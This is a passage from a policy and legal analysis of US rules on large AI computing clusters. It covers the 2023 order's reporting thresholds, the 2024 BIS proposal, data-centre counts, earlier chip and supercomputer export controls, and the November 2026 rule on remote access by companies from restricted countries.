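This conversion assumes that the order's figure refers to 16-bit operations. At 8 bits, the same 10²⁰ operations per second would be 800 million TPP, and at 4 bits, 400 million. Using TPP avoids this ambiguity only if the rule is written in TPP from the start, because converting later requires a precision that the drafters left out.

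The drafters could have used something like it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote its main export control on AI chips, which used TPP, and said it did so partly to simplify the calculations. The new rule took effect on 17 November 2023, less than three weeks after President Biden signed the order. When BIS proposed its own cluster definition ten months later, it included the counting convention for a multiply-and-add and illustrated it with a formula, but did not multiply by the number of bits. BIS gave no reason, but may have felt bound to keep the order's unit, although it changed other parts of the definition.

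### How many clusters pass the threshold

There is probably no reliable count for 2023. BIS did not publish one, and Pilz and colleagues estimated that their dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They also found that the leading systems became 2.5 times as powerful each year at 16 bits. Extrapolating back from Colossus in March 2025 gives a rough estimate for the largest system in October 2023 of 0.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ at 8 bits. Colossus may have been ahead of the trend, which would make these figures too high. The order's threshold was therefore most likely above the capacity of every existing cluster at 16 bits, and close to that of the largest at 8 bits.

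Epoch AI publishes better data for 2024 onwards, in a table of large data centres and their estimated capacity at various dates. The table measures capacity in "H100-equivalents". One H100-equivalent is an H100's 8-bit rate, so 50,500 of them make 10²⁰ operations per second at 8 bits. Some chips, including the H100 and the B300, run half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, so with those chips it takes about 101,000 H100-equivalents to reach 10²⁰ at 16 bits.

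| Precision | H100-equivalents needed | Sites above, end of September 2024 | Sites above, 11 June 2026 | Of these, in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | About 101,000 | 0 or 1 | 25 | 23 |
| 8-bit | About 50,500 | 3 | 34 | 31 |

(The 2026 counts leave out an entry labelled as a test, which duplicates a Google site in Omaha.)

The uncertain site in September 2024 was Colossus, which Epoch AI lists at about 100,000 H100-equivalents from 2 September. If it had exactly 100,000 H100s, its capacity was 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 16 bits, one per cent below the threshold, and almost double the threshold at 8 bits. BIS published its proposal, with its estimate of zero to 15 companies, on 11 September. It had not specified which precision to use, and whether Colossus, the country's best-known AI cluster, exceeded the threshold depended on that choice.

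By February 2025 Colossus had doubled in size and passed the threshold at either precision. By 2026 the choice of precision mattered less for the largest sites because they were so far above the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2026 its changelog listed the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, about ten times the threshold at 16 bits and twenty times at 8 bits.

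The same changelog adds two more Meta sites above 101,000, Aiken and Los Lunas. With the 25 from June, that makes at least 27 worldwide at 16 bits, unless Epoch AI has since revised any of those 25 below that threshold. Other sites in the June table were due to pass it over the summer, so the number is probably higher.

The number of owners has not grown in the same way. The 23 American sites in June belonged to eight companies: Google had seven, Meta and Microsoft four each, Amazon three, SpaceXAI (the present owner of Colossus) two, and CoreWeave, Fluidstack and Oracle one each. A rule that covered 23 sites would have meant longer reports than BIS expected in 2024, but the number of cluster owners reporting would still have been within its estimate. Many of the extra reports would also have described additions to sites the government already knew about. The growth in computing power is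 therefore a weaker argument for raising the threshold than it first appears, at least if the aim is to spare small companies.

El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the largest public AI supercomputer in the 2025 dataset, had 22 per cent of the capacity of Colossus, or about 0.44 × 10²⁰ at 16 bits. Doubling this for 8-bit arithmetic still leaves it below the fixed threshold of 10²⁰, which Colossus, a leading private cluster, had already passed by early 2025.

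### How far to trust the counts

A site in Epoch AI's table is not necessarily a cluster. Epoch AI groups buildings that are close together, usually within 10 kilometres, and notes that they "may or may not be networked together". If two buildings at a site have no fast link between them, an owner would have to calculate each one's capacity separately, and both might fall below the threshold. Some of the 25 sites might therefore not have met the definition.

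The capacities are also estimates, which Epoch AI bases on satellite images, permits and company statements and revises as evidence arrives. Its June table listed the Lake Mariner site in New York at about 110,000 H100-equivalents at the end of May 2026, just above the 16-bit threshold. By the autumn the changelog listed it at 59,000, until a large addition on 31 October raised it to 293,000. The changelog also shows the estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, falling from 97,000 to 53,000 in one revision, after Epoch AI changed its view of which chips were there. Errors of this size do not matter for Abilene, but they could put a site near the threshold on the wrong side of it.

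Missing sites are a larger problem. Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI Data Center* that its data covered 26 per cent of global AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026, or 5.2 million H100-equivalents in operation out of 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025. It had looked for the largest sites first and thought it unlikely that many bigger ones remained undiscovered. But a site at the 16-bit threshold was by then only about a seventh the size of the largest, so it could more easily have been missed. The 15 million H100-equivalents outside the data would be enough for almost 150 clusters of exactly threshold size. The real number must be far lower, since companies also spread chips across many smaller facilities, but public data don't show how much lower.

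The earlier dataset's coverage was incomplete and varied by company. Pilz and colleagues estimated that they had found 43 per cent of Meta's capacity, 20 per cent of Microsoft's, 10 per cent of Amazon Web Services' and none of Apple's. They noted that companies may publicise their largest systems and have no reason to describe smaller ones. Compulsory reports would have been most useful for clusters that passed the reporting threshold but were too small for companies to publicise.

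### Computer export limits in the 1990s

The United States had already tried fixed capacity limits for computers in the 1990s, when exporters needed licences to sell powerful computers to many countries. The government measured capacity in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like TPP, MTOPS gave more weight to higher-precision operations, but the difference was smaller, with a 64-bit operation counting in full and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds.

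From January 1996, an exporter needed a licence to sell a computer above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in a group of countries that included China, India and Russia. The limit for military buyers was 2,000. Ordinary business computers soon reached these levels as processors got faster, and the government raised the limits several times. By early 2002 the limit for the same group was 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the 1996 civilian limit.

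Raising the performance limit accounted for faster chips but not for buyers who connected smaller machines. In its December 2000 report *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*, the GAO found that licensing individual machines could not stop countries of concern from linking many uncontrolled computers to exceed the limit. It also judged MTOPS to be an outdated measure of computer performance.

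The 2023 order avoided part of this problem by adding together the capacity of separate machines. Splitting a cluster into 10,000 small servers does not lower its peak capacity if they share a fast network in one data centre. But the reach of such a rule depends on which machines it counts together.

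## Testing the network and drawing the boundary of a site

Both cluster definitions counted machines together if they were "transitively connected by data center networking" at speeds above 100 Gbit/s in the 2023 order and 300 Gbit/s in the 2024 proposal. Neither text defines a data center, data center networking or a transitive connection. Owners therefore had to decide which links the speed threshold applied to, and some links in an AI data center are nine times as fast as others.

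### The links, from the inside out

The fastest links join chips in the same server. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with the other chips in its server over NVLink, Nvidia's own type of connection. That figure counts both directions, so the chip can send 450 gigabytes per second, or 3,600 Gbit/s. A B300 can send twice as much. In Nvidia's rack of 72 B300s, NVLink joins all 72 chips across 18 servers.

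Links between servers are slower than links within them. A typical server with eight H100s has eight network ports, one for each chip, that run at 400 Gbit/s each. In a B300 server, each of the eight ports runs at 800 Gbit/s. Cables connect the ports to switches, which pass the data on, and a few layers of switches can join tens of thousands of chips. Network makers quote the speed in one direction only, so an H100 can send data to another chip in its own server nine times as fast as to a chip in a different server.

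Data travels between buildings over optical fibre. A single fibre connection commonly runs at 400 or 800 Gbit/s over distances of up to a few kilometres, as fast as a port inside the building. The bottleneck is usually the number of connections. For 60,000 chips in one hall to each send data to another hall at 400 Gbit/s at the same time, the owner would need 60,000 connections of that speed, and few owners would pay for so many.

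Standard equipment can send 400 Gbit/s between sites on one wavelength of light over about 100 kilometres, and a pair of fibres can carry dozens of wavelengths at once. The distance delays the signal by about half a millisecond each way but does not in itself reduce the data rate. A connection between two cities can therefore exceed either threshold, so a speed test alone cannot show where one site ends and the next begins.

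### One port, one server or one path

"Over 100 Gbit/s" could describe a single port, all of one server's ports combined, or the slowest link on the path between two machines.

A test based on ports is the easiest to apply, because network equipment comes in standard speeds. The table uses the generations of InfiniBand, a type of network built for supercomputers and AI clusters. Ethernet, the more general standard, comes in the same speeds.

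| One port (Gbit/s) | InfiniBand generation | Nvidia chip typically used with it | Over 100? | Over 300? | All ports of a typical AI server (Gbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | EDR | V100 (2017) | No | No | 400 |
| 200 | HDR | A100 (2020) | Yes | No | 1,600 |
| 400 | NDR | H100 (2022) | Yes | Yes | 3,200 |
| 800 | XDR | B300 (2025) | Yes | Yes | 6,400 |

A 100 Gbit/s port just fails the order's test, which requires more than 100 Gbit/s. The signal on the cable runs at about 103 Gbit/s, but the extra is encoding overhead, and the port delivers 100 Gbit/s of data. Standard port speeds go from 200 to 400 Gbit/s, so the proposed threshold of 300 falls between two generations. That is a natural place for a port threshold but has no obvious meaning for a server's total bandwidth, which is probably the best evidence that BIS was thinking of ports.

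Raising the network threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s would have excluded few large clusters. The A100 is the chip that most often came with 200 Gbit/s ports, and a cluster would need about 320,000 of them to reach 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits, far more than any known cluster contains. The higher threshold mattered mainly for newer chips on cheaper networks.

A port test can also treat servers with the same total bandwidth differently. Amazon's cloud service rents out a server with eight H100s and 32 network connections of 100 Gbit/s each, which total 3,200 Gbit/s, the same as eight ports of 400. A cluster of 110,000 H100s in these servers would have failed the port test under both the order and the proposal, while the same chips with 400 Gbit/s ports would have passed both. Many 400 Gbit/s ports can also run as two ports of 200, so on this reading an owner's choice of cabling could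 have decided whether the proposal applied.

Adding up all of a server's ports avoids this problem, but then every AI server in the table passes both thresholds, including the one from 2017. The test would exclude only ordinary servers, which often have one or two ports of 25 or 100 Gbit/s. Those servers add very little capacity for AI training, so the network condition would hardly change which clusters an owner had to report.

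That leaves the slowest link on the path, which fits the word "transitively" best.

### How a chain of links makes one set

Suppose three machines form a chain:

A — 400 Gbit/s — B — 400 Gbit/s — C

No cable runs from A to C, but data can travel between them through B, and both links are faster than either threshold. A, B and C are therefore one set, and the owner adds up their capacity. If the link from B to C ran at only 50 Gbit/s, A and B would be one set and C would be on its own. C would rejoin the set if it also had a 400 Gbit/s link to A, because a slow link does not matter when data can take a fast route around it.

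The same procedure works for a real cluster:

1. Draw every machine and switch as a point, and every link as a line marked with its speed.
2. Erase the lines that are not faster than the threshold.
3. Treat each group of machines that can still reach one another as one set.
4. Add up the peak capacity of each set and compare it with 10²⁰.

The second step is essential. Cables connect almost every computer in the world, directly or indirectly, so without a minimum speed the whole internet would count as one cluster.

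Neither text includes a rule for counting parallel cables. An owner who wanted to avoid reporting could have argued that the 32 connections on Amazon's server were separate 100 Gbit/s links. The sensible approach is to count all the cables between the same two points as one link, which in this case would run at 3,200 Gbit/s.

A chain test also doesn't account for how many machines share a link. Suppose one 400 Gbit/s connection joins two halls with 55,000 H100s each. The halls count as one set, with a combined capacity of about 1.09 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits, just as they would if 1,000 such connections joined them. But a model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits, which would take 40 seconds to send over one connection and 0.04 seconds over 1,000. If the halls had to exchange that much data after every batch, they would work together very badly over the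 single connection.

This may not matter much for a reporting rule. Counting two poorly connected halls as one cluster means the owner files an extra report, and the owner could later improve the connection by adding fibre, without buying any chips. A licensing rule would need a more precise test, because the same mistake could block a sale.

### Where one data centre ends

The order's other condition was that the machines be "physically co-located in a single datacenter". This clearly includes two halls in the same building and excludes two sites in different states, but it is hard to apply to a campus with several buildings.

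Companies often use "data centre" for a whole campus. Meta calls its group of buildings in Prineville, Oregon, the Prineville Data Center. The order also required owners to report each cluster's location, and for the government's purposes a campus has one location. But each building may have its own power supply, cooling and network core, and engineers often call each one a data centre. The drafters also included the word "single", so they meant to exclude something. The campus reading seems slightly stronger when the buildings are close together and have one owner, but a lawyer could have defended either reading.

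The order, as published in the Federal Register, repeats this wording in a passage on foreign customers who train large models on US cloud services. The uncertainty over campuses therefore also affected the duty planned in that passage.

BIS avoided the question in 2024 by dropping the condition, but this made the phrase "data center networking" more important, and the proposal uses it inconsistently. The request for comments in the Federal Register describes machines connected by "networking of over 300 Gbit/s", while the text of the regulation has "data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s". The wording could determine whether a company must report. Suppose a cloud company has five sites, each with a peak capacity of 0.3 × 10²⁰, connected by 400 Gbit/s fibre. If any networking counts, the company has one cluster of 1.5 × 10²⁰ and must report it, but if only the network inside a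 data centre counts, it has five small clusters and nothing to report.

Industry usage supports the narrower reading. Equipment makers sell the links between sites as a separate category, "data center interconnect". Google, which designs its own AI chips, uses "data center network" for the network that joins large groups of chips and a different name for the direct links within each group. By that usage, "data center networking" would exclude both long-distance fibre and connections such as NVLink.

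But if "data center networking" already meant a network inside one data centre, as the narrower reading holds, the order's condition about a single data centre was unnecessary, and removing it in 2024 changed nothing. Lawyers usually prefer a reading that gives every phrase some effect, so the wider reading is probably better as a matter of law. However, it could make a cloud company's entire regional network count as one cluster, which BIS may not have intended. The November 2026 rule has a separate term, "linked data centers", for sites that work as one pooled resource.

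### Two halls on one campus

In the earlier example, a company has two neighbouring halls that can each perform 0.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second, measured at 16 bits, and that pass the threshold only when counted together. The halls could be in separate buildings 500 metres apart on one campus, each with 60,600 H100s and a 400 Gbit/s port on every chip.

First the company joins the halls with fibre connections of 800 Gbit/s. Under the order, it must report only if the campus counts as a single data centre. It would almost certainly have had to report under the proposal, because the connection uses the same kind of switches and fibre as the network inside each hall. The company could argue that this is not data centre networking, but that argument would be weaker here than for a link between two cities.

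If the company had installed a single 100 Gbit/s connection, the speed would not be over 100 Gbit/s, so the halls would be separate sets under both texts and the company would report nothing. With a single 200 Gbit/s connection, the result would depend on which text applied.

| Link between the halls | Order, if the campus is one data centre | Order, if each building is a data centre | Proposal |
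|---|---|---|---|
| 800 Gbit/s | Report | No report | Report, if the link is data center networking |
| 200 Gbit/s | Report | No report | No report |
| 100 Gbit/s | No report | No report | No report |

These answers assume that the test applies to the slowest link on the path. If it applies to each server's total bandwidth, every machine on the campus passes with 3,200 Gbit/s, and even the 100 Gbit/s connection might be enough to join the halls. It would also be unclear whether the slow link joins the halls if the company laid eight 100 Gbit/s cables side by side.

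The definitions also leave unclear whether the capacity threshold applies to a set of machines or to the whole cluster. Both describe a computing cluster that "has a set of machines" with certain properties, the last of which is the peak capacity. The natural reading is that the set itself must reach 10²⁰. In its request for comments, however, BIS wrote of "clusters having a set of machines" on a fast network "and having" the required performance, which applies the threshold to the whole cluster. Under that wording, a fast network inside one hall could satisfy the network condition while the capacity of both halls counted. The company would then have to report despite the slow link between the halls, provided that the two halls counted as one cluster in the ordinary sense of the word. BIS probably did not notice the difference.

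In this example, the choice of precision matters more than any of these points. At 8 bits, each hall has a peak capacity of 1.2 × 10²⁰, so each passes the threshold alone, and whether the company must report no longer depends on the link between them.

If the company replaces the 100 Gbit/s connection with an 800 Gbit/s one, it may create a reportable cluster without adding any computing power. The order covered anyone who possessed a cluster, so the company would have had to report it. Under the proposal, the company would have had to report it only if laying fibre counted as "developing" a cluster, which is a fair reading of the word.

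### The limit on chip-to-chip speed

Nobody appears to have tested the network condition for clusters, in court or otherwise. The closest precedent is an export control on individual chips that used a speed threshold for one year.

BIS released the control on 7 October 2022, and it took effect for chips on 21 October. Under this control, a company needed a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip met two criteria. The first, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide to the new export categories, was an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs" of 600 gigabytes per second or more, not counting links to volatile memory (a chip's working memory). The second was a score of at least 4,800 on an early form of total processing performance (TPP).

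The wording specified the total of all connections and counted both directions, two points that the cluster definitions left open a year later. One commenter still asked BIS to explain how to calculate the rate.

Nvidia's A100 had a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. In November 2022, a month after BIS released the control, Nvidia announced the A800, a version for the Chinese market with slower links but the same speed for AI calculations. It followed in 2023 with the H800, a similarly modified version of the H100.

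| Chip | Chip-to-chip rate, both directions (gigabytes per second) | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 312 | 4,992 |
| A800 | 400 | 312 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 900 | 990 | 15,840 |
| H800 | 400 | 990 | 15,840 |

This was legal, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out. On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a revised control, in force from 17 November, that removed the speed criterion. In its summary of the change, BIS cited public comments, recent technological developments and its analysis of how the earlier rule had affected national security. In the rule itself, BIS wrote more specifically that it had learned that certain additional chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones.

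Under the new version, a chip sold for data centres was restricted if its TPP was 4,800 or more, whatever the speed of its links. The A800, at 4,992, was just over the line. BIS also added a measure of performance density, which divides a chip's TPP by its area, and restricted some chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their density was high enough. This was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones that were equally powerful together. (In answer to the commenter who had asked about the transfer rate, BIS wrote that it was keeping that criterion. This looks like an editing mistake, since the new criteria do not include it.)

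Later events support BIS's view that slower links were a modest handicap. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers arranged the work to suit the slower connections. V3 performed about as well as leading American models of the time on many tests. This shows that a company could train a strong model on chips that met the 2022 limit, though not how much faster the training would have gone on H100s.

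The precedent applies only partly to clusters. Nvidia slowed the H800's links inside the server, but the H800 could still use the same 400 Gbit/s network between servers as the H100. The incentives also differ. A chip over the 2022 limits needed a licence that BIS would normally refuse, so Nvidia stood to lose a large market. The owner of a cluster over the 2023 threshold would only have had to file a report, and few companies would redesign a network to avoid that.

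BIS also had a reason to keep a speed test for clusters after dropping it for chips. A chip's performance can be measured without reference to its connections. A cluster consists of connected machines, so its definition needs some test of connection to avoid adding together unrelated hardware. The chip episode mainly supports keeping that test simple and setting its threshold low, so that a modest reduction in speed does not take a powerful system outside the rule.

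### Bounding a machine by its volume

A definition can also set the boundary of a machine by physical volume instead of network speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which also introduced the limit on chip-to-chip speed, defined a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, "within a 41,600 ft3 or smaller envelope". A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second. The envelope is about 1,180 cubic metres, about the size of a room 20 metres square and just under three metres high.

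BIS used this definition to require licences for items that an exporter knew would go into a supercomputer in China. It was concerned about scientific simulation for weapons, and cited two Chinese supercomputers, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, that the US government believed were used in nuclear explosive activities. This concern explains why the definition, unlike the order, specifies a numerical precision.

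About 1,500 H100s reach 100 petaflops at 64 bits. With eight chips in a server and four servers in a rack, they fill about 47 racks, which fit easily into the envelope. At 16 bits the same chips reach about 1.5 per cent of the capacity threshold in the 2023 order, so the supercomputer definition covers much smaller systems than the order does.

By this test, each of the two halls contains a supercomputer, regardless of the link between them. Each hall has about 4,060 petaflops at 64 bits, and any 1,500 of its chips packed densely enough to fit inside the envelope would reach the threshold. An inspector could check this with a floor plan and a list of chips, without seeing a network diagram.

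Volume is also a poor substitute for connection because it favours systems that are spread out. If an owner placed the same 1,500 chips in a hall ten times as large, with the racks far apart, perhaps no envelope of the permitted size would contain enough of them to meet the threshold, even though a fast network could still make them work as one machine. A fixed volume also takes in more systems every year, because chip makers keep fitting more performance into each rack.

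The definition still implies some test of connection, because a note to it refers to "closely coupled compute cores". When a commenter asked what that meant, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied in 2023 that supercomputers typically have thousands of cores working in parallel in the same location, with a high-speed connection such as InfiniBand or Ethernet, and that computers linked over long distances through the internet do not qualify. It added that the note was a general description and imposed no extra requirement. BIS gave no threshold in Gbit/s, so exporters cannot design a system to stay just below one, but they also have no clear answer on whether two buildings joined by private fibre count as one supercomputer.

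Another commenter said that an operator in China could upgrade a computer past the threshold after the sale, using parts from other suppliers, and the original exporter would have no way of knowing. BIS answered that it did not expect exporters to get a statement from every computer user in China, only to consider information they received in the normal course of business, and that it would add more supercomputer operators to its list of restricted entities. A test of network speed has the same problem, but a domestic reporting rule is easier to apply in this respect because it puts the duty on the owner, who knows what the cluster contains and when its network changes.

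## Applying the November 2026 rule to overseas data centres

The interim final rule of November 2026 applies to a data centre abroad based on how much computing power it supplies to companies from restricted countries, so the size of the whole site matters much less than who its customers are. The rule sets no network-speed threshold.

BIS issued the rule because Chinese companies, which could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, appeared to be able to rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a law-firm blog post, reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top importers of these chips while data centres there sold computing power to customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes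 the aim as preventing companies from using such arrangements to get around the limits on physical shipments. The rule's introduction adds that companies that can rent enough advanced chips, wherever the chips are, can train and run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation.

### The licence test, step by step

The rule adds a section 744.24 to the export regulations. A company needs a licence under it when a transaction meets five conditions:

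1. The goods are advanced AI chips, servers containing them, or related software and technology.
2. The company exports the goods, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country.
3. It has "knowledge" that they are destined for a data centre that provides, or will provide, access to computing power in the way that conditions 4 and 5 describe.
4. The access amounts to more than 12 million aggregate TPP.
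5. The computing power goes "to or for" a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a Group D:5 country.

The covered goods are in two categories of the US control list, 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Products from other categories, such as encryption equipment, count if they contain the same chips. High-bandwidth memory sold on its own does not. A foreign-made product with only a small share of American content normally falls outside US export rules, but that allowance does not apply here, so a server assembled in Vietnam around Nvidia chips is covered.

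In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS has broadened the term further by telling exporters what they must find out. A note to the new section, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), requires them to get information about the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether people or companies from restricted countries own or control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, Holland & Knight and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) both write that BIS will presume the exporter knew of a forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) more mildly calls the lack of an answer a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping. On either account, not asking doesn't help the exporter. BIS can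 also require a licence for a particular shipment, whatever the exporter knows, by informing the company that it needs one.

The headquarters test covers the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company because of its parent. It probably also covers the Shanghai subsidiary of a German carmaker, because the subsidiary's own headquarters are in China, but probably not a sales office that belongs directly to the carmaker. Hong Kong counts as part of China.

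The word "for" extends the test beyond the customer who signs the contract. If a start-up in Singapore with no Chinese owners rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a company in Beijing, the data centre is supplying computing power for the Beijing company, even though the two have no contract. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's explanation that the licence requirement also covers a customer who is "providing SI models to a D:5 company" ("SI" is the rule's term for AI). That phrase arguably covers a Japanese developer that trains a model for its own business and later sells access to a Chinese retailer, though it would be odd to treat all of the developer's training as work for the retailer.

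BIS will consider licence applications case by case, whereas under the 2023 rules it presumed it would refuse licences to ship advanced chips to China. Renting to a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of approval, at least on paper, than selling to one.

### Counting to 12 million

An H100's total processing performance (TPP), its speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes, is 15,840. The threshold is 12 million, so 758 H100s are enough to cross it, or 95 servers with eight chips each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's figure of about 750, which probably comes from rounding the H100's TPP up to 16,000. Only 201 of the newer B300s are needed, fewer than three full racks.

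In each row of this table, the customers are companies from restricted countries.

| Arrangement | Computing power supplied to them (TPP) | Over 12 million? |
|---|---|---|
| One site rents out 757 H100s | 11,990,880 | No |
| One site rents out 758 H100s | 12,006,720 | Yes |
| One site rents out 201 B300s | 12,060,000 | Yes |
| Two linked sites rent out 400 H100s each | 12,672,000 | Yes |
| Two sites that are not linked rent out 400 H100s each | 6,336,000 per site | No |
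| A site with 20,000 H100s rents out 500 of them | 7,920,000 | No |

The last row shows why the 12 million is not directly comparable with the threshold in the 2023 order. The order counted every chip in a cluster, whoever used it, whereas section 744.24 counts only the computing power that goes to restricted companies. At 16-bit precision, a data centre in Malaysia with 101,000 H100s would have the capacity of a reportable cluster under the order, but it would need no licence under the new section if all its customers were Malaysian banks. A site with 800 H100s, far too small for the order, would need a licence if it rented them all to a company in Shenzhen.

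How to count several customers is less clear. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one passage to computing power supplied to "an entity" from a restricted country, and in another to power supplied to "companies". If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s at the same site, each has access to about 4.8 million TPP, and together they have about 14.3 million. The security argument is weaker for three separate customers than for one, since none of them can train a model on all 900 chips unless they cooperate. But a careful operator would add the three amounts together, because "companies" could be read as referring to their combined total, and the operator may not know whether they are cooperating.

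Another problem is that TPP is a rate, and BIS mentions no minimum rental period in its summary of the rule. A customer who rents 758 H100s for a weekend therefore has access to as much TPP as one who rents them for a year, although the second can do far more computation.

The rule is even harder to apply to shared services. Suppose a data centre uses 5,000 H100s to run a finished model for customers worldwide, and Chinese companies send 2 per cent of the requests. Those companies use 100 chips on average, well under the threshold, but any of the 5,000 might handle a given request, and the test is about "access". Counting all 5,000 would give 79 million TPP, and ordinary online AI services would then need licences to serve a few Chinese customers. BIS may not intend this, and companies that run such services have good reason to ask about it in their comments.

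### Why a smaller site may still need a licence

An older provision, section 744.23(a)(3), requires a licence for advanced AI hardware "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. It has no 12 million threshold. Holland & Knight reports that BIS asserted in the introduction to the November rule that "for an entity" had always covered chips in a third country if such an entity was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the data centre's total computing power.

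Under BIS's reading, a site with 600 H100s that rents 400 to a Chinese company has a compliance problem because the company has two-thirds of the site, even though the 400 chips come to only 6.3 million TPP and the new section 744.24 does not apply. If the same company rented 800 H100s at a site with 20,000, it would have only 4 per cent of the total, but the 12.7 million TPP would require a licence under section 744.24. An exporter therefore has to check both how much computing power a customer rents and what share of the site that represents.

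### Linked data centres

The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites on a network that lets them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". A digital connection between sites is enough for them to count as linked. Neither Morrison Foerster's description nor Holland & Knight's specifies a distance or a network speed in Gbit/s.

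An operator might rent 400 H100s to a Chinese company at each of two sites 300 kilometres apart, with a 10 Gbit/s connection between them. Under the 2024 proposal, this link would have been far too slow for the sites to count as one set of machines. Under the November rule, whether they count together depends on how the operator runs them. If its software sends each of the customer's jobs to whichever site has free chips, the sites share resources and balance workloads, so the operator must count all 800 chips together and is over the threshold. If each site has its own storage, job queue and staff, they are probably not linked, and each counts separately at 6.3 million TPP. A common owner and a shared billing system would hardly be enough to link them.

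A backup site that keeps copies of the first site's data but never shares its jobs is a closer case. Katten gives the definition as "share resources, balance workloads *or* replicate data", while Morrison Foerster has "and". Copying data might be enough to link the two sites under "or", but not under "and". Operators should check the regulation itself before relying on either summary. The phrase "as a unified whole" points towards treating the sites as separate either way, since a site that only holds backups adds nothing to the computing power available for a job.

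This definition is harder to evade than a speed threshold, because replacing a 400 Gbit/s connection with several slower ones makes no difference if the sites still work as one pool. It is also much harder to check, since a chip exporter in California can read a port's speed off a data sheet but cannot see how a data centre in Johor schedules its jobs, and must rely on what the operator tells it. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they sell to restricted companies from the rest, and expects companies to comment on how to add up linked sites.

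### When the customer changes but the chips stay put

Suppose a Thai data centre bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 to serve local banks. In 2027 it signs a contract letting a Chinese company use 800 of them. The data centre now needs a licence, even though nobody ships anything.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reaches this result through the concept of an in-country transfer. In export law, this includes a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country, so the new contract can count as a transfer of the 800 chips. BIS requires the data centre's owner or operator, or any other party making the transfer, to get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies whether or not that party was involved in the original sale.

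Overseas operators may not know about this rule, so BIS requires exporters to tell them. When an exporter ships covered goods without a licence, it must inform the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will need BIS's approval, and that the recipient must follow BIS's guidance on checking customers. BIS does not routinely receive a copy of this notice, as far as the law firms' accounts show.

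### Records and reports

Most of the information collected under the rule stays with companies. An exporter must obtain and keep evidence of the data centre's customer checks, and be able to provide it. BIS would see these records in an investigation or if it asked for them, but they do not give it a running list of data centres. BIS learns more from a licence application, because the applicant has to explain a particular arrangement, but a company that stays below the threshold has no reason to apply.

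There are two kinds of regular or one-off report, both attached to exemptions.

The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" covers AI tools that suggest products or content to users, such as those of online shops and social media companies. BIS does not think they pose the same threat to national security. Holland & Knight quotes a definition under which companies must have designed the tools exclusively for this purpose and must use them for nothing else. Anyone relying on the exemption must submit an online report containing the information required by section 744.24(b)(2). If a Chinese retailer uses 1,000 H100s to rank products during the day and to train a chatbot at night, the exemption does not apply. This may be difficult to verify, because the same chips can do both jobs and the data centre's operator may not see which one the customer is running.

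A different exemption requires monthly reports. It lets companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent receive advanced chips without a licence in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

Lawyers disagree about who has to file these reports. Katten writes that the American recipients must report monthly. Morrison Foerster places the duty on the exporter, re-exporter or transferor. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) also mentions monthly reports but advises companies to determine who is responsible for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes in its summary only that the exemption applies "provided certain reporting requirements are met", without specifying who must meet them.

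Morrison Foerster's account fits the structure of the rule better. The exporter would otherwise need a licence, so it makes sense for the exporter to meet the condition for not having one. Katten may still be right in many cases, because an American company that receives chips in Malaysia and then passes them to another of its sites there becomes a transferor itself. Until BIS publishes guidance, an exporter and its customer would be wise to check the wording of section 742.6(a)(6)(iii), which contains the requirement for the five countries, and then agree in their contract who files.

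This exemption does not remove the need for a licence under section 744.24. An American cloud company can receive 5,000 H100s in Malaysia without a licence for the destination, but if it intends to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Beijing, the supplier or the cloud company will need a licence for that use.

### The United Arab Emirates

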